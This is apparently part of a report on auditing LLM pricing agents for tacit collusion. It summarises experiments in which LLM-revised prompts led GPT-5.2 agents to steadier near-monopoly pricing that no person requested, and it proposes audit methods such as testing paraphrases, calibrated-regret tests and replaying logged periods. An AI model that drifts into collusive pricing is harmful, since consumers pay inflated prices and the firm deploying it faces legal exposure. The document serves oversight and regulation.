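Firms increasingly let software write their prompts, which makes the writer's intent an even weaker guide to what a prompt will do. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied what happens when an LLM revises pricing guidance to increase profit. Two GPT-5.2 agents started with a general instruction to maximise profit and no extra guidance. They competed in four simulated markets of 30 periods each, and then an LLM read the records and wrote guidance for both agents to use in the next round. Tian barred the LLM from including specific prices in the guidance or using it to pass secrets.

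After three rounds of revision, the agents' prices were more stable and each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly benchmark (p = 0.03). Tian describes the resulting guidance as a strategy of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by reacting to each other without any agreement or communication. No person had written this guidance or asked for it. The more stable pricing carried over to four new markets. However, prices had been above competitive levels before any revision, and total profit didn't rise significantly, so the revisions seem to have made coordination steadier but not more profitable overall.

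Two independent merchants would probably get less coordination than Tian's agents did, because those agents shared one set of guidance. An LLM wrote it to raise their combined profit, using sales and profit records from both sides. This is closer to a software vendor tuning one prompt for all its customers. Such a vendor might face legal risks that P1 users don't, because it would be pooling competitors' confidential data. If the customers knew this and followed the resulting prices, the arrangement would start to resemble the one alleged against the Atlantic City hotels.

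### What an audit would need

Much of the official advice to companies concerns data. In September 2026 Glad urged them to know what data go into a pricing tool, where its outputs go, and whether it pools competitors' non-public information. An agent prompted with P1 would pass such a review, because the problem is how it sets prices, not the data it receives.

Fish and colleagues ask what the best practices are and how firms should monitor their pricing algorithms, but they leave both questions open and offer no audit procedure. Jain and Kiran recommend stress-testing the wording of prompts, as does the CMA, which also suggests adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions need testing too, because in the experiments so far they have sometimes done too little and sometimes pushed prices almost down to cost. The other steps below are inferences from the experiments, not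 the researchers' recommendations.

The audit should test the exact agent that the firm will use, including its full prompt, model version, settings and notes. P1 and P2 differ by only a few phrases, so a summary of the prompt could leave out wording that affects prices. A small change of version can matter as well. When Garra looked for a cheaper substitute for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 failed the preliminary test of pricing without a competitor, but DeepSeek-V3.1 passed it. The notes matter because the agent reads its own earlier plans every period, and the implantation experiments showed that replacing them can change the next price. Testing only a fresh copy would miss the effect of notes written over months of use.

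The agent can then be tested against copies of itself, which is realistic because competing sellers may buy the same tool. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised chatbots, already offers several for pricing, so rivals could easily end up with identical instructions. But the audit should also include other models and prompts, because an agent's price depends partly on its opponent, as the runs that paired P1 with P2 showed. A prompt could look more dangerous than it would be in a mixed market if the agent faced only copies of itself, or look safe if it faced only an aggressive opponent.

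A firm can test paraphrases of its prompt to see whether a result depends on the exact wording. If prices stay near the competitive level across several paraphrases, the firm can make small edits with some confidence. If prices vary widely, a good result with the current wording is weak evidence about the next one.

An audit needs enough complete runs of each combination of wording and opponent, because the 300 prices within a run are not independent observations. The earlier estimates ranged from about seven runs per prompt to more than thirty. Testing five wordings against three opponents, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 300 runs. Garra's project, with more than 80 runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, cost about $100, so at that rate 300 runs would cost a few hundred dollars. A more expensive model could cost far more, and Garra couldn't afford GPT-4.

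The auditor should compare the resulting prices with a competitive benchmark and should not rely on the agent's stated reasoning. The firm would need to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, prompt or memory, because each change creates a different agent. If the provider can update the model without notice, the firm would also need to repeat the tests on a schedule.

### Where costs and demand are unknown

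In the simulation, anyone can calculate the Nash price, because the researchers chose the costs and the demand formula. In a real market, a high price might reflect high costs or strong demand. A firm usually has a fair idea of its own costs but has to estimate how many customers it would lose at a higher price, and an outside auditor may know neither.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, develop an audit based on calibrated regret that uses the seller's own records and doesn't require knowing its exact cost. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes the periods with that price and calculates how much more the seller could have earned with the best alternative price, given the demand in those periods. The seller passes if the average missed profit shrinks towards zero over time.

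In the GPT-4 market, two firms that hold the monopoly price would fail the test. Each could earn about 7.4 more per period by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92, and this missed profit does not shrink over time. At the Nash price, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. But failing the test doesn't prove collusion, because an agent that prices badly also misses profit.

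Uncertainty about costs makes the test more lenient, because the auditor has to pass the seller if any plausible cost would make its prices competitive. The true unit cost in the GPT-4 market is 1, but the demand formula implies that a firm with a cost of about 1.53 would charge the monopoly price of 1.92 even if it were competing normally. An auditor who couldn't rule out a cost that high would have to accept monopoly pricing. The average price of 1.69 that GPT-4 agents charged under P2 would pass if the auditor couldn't rule out a cost of only about 1.25. These figures assume that the auditor knows the demand formula, which in practice would also have to be estimated.

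To estimate demand, a firm needs sales data at different prices, and an agent that has settled on one price provides little of that. Experimenting on real customers costs money and takes time. At one price a day, a 300-period run would take about ten months, and the firm could not repeat it under the same conditions. A simulation based on estimated demand is more practical, but any error in the estimate would carry over to its benchmark.

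An LLM agent makes one part of the audit easier, because an auditor with complete logs and access to the same model version can rerun any past period with a different last price for the rival and see how the agent's price changes. This could show whether the agent punishes price cuts, even if the auditor doesn't know costs or demand.

The rival's agent is harder to test. The CMA cites research by Keppo and colleagues suggesting that a more diverse set of agents can lower the risk of collusion, but a firm controls only its own agent and may not know what its competitors use. Asking competitors could create a legal problem, since the CMA tells businesses to take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals.
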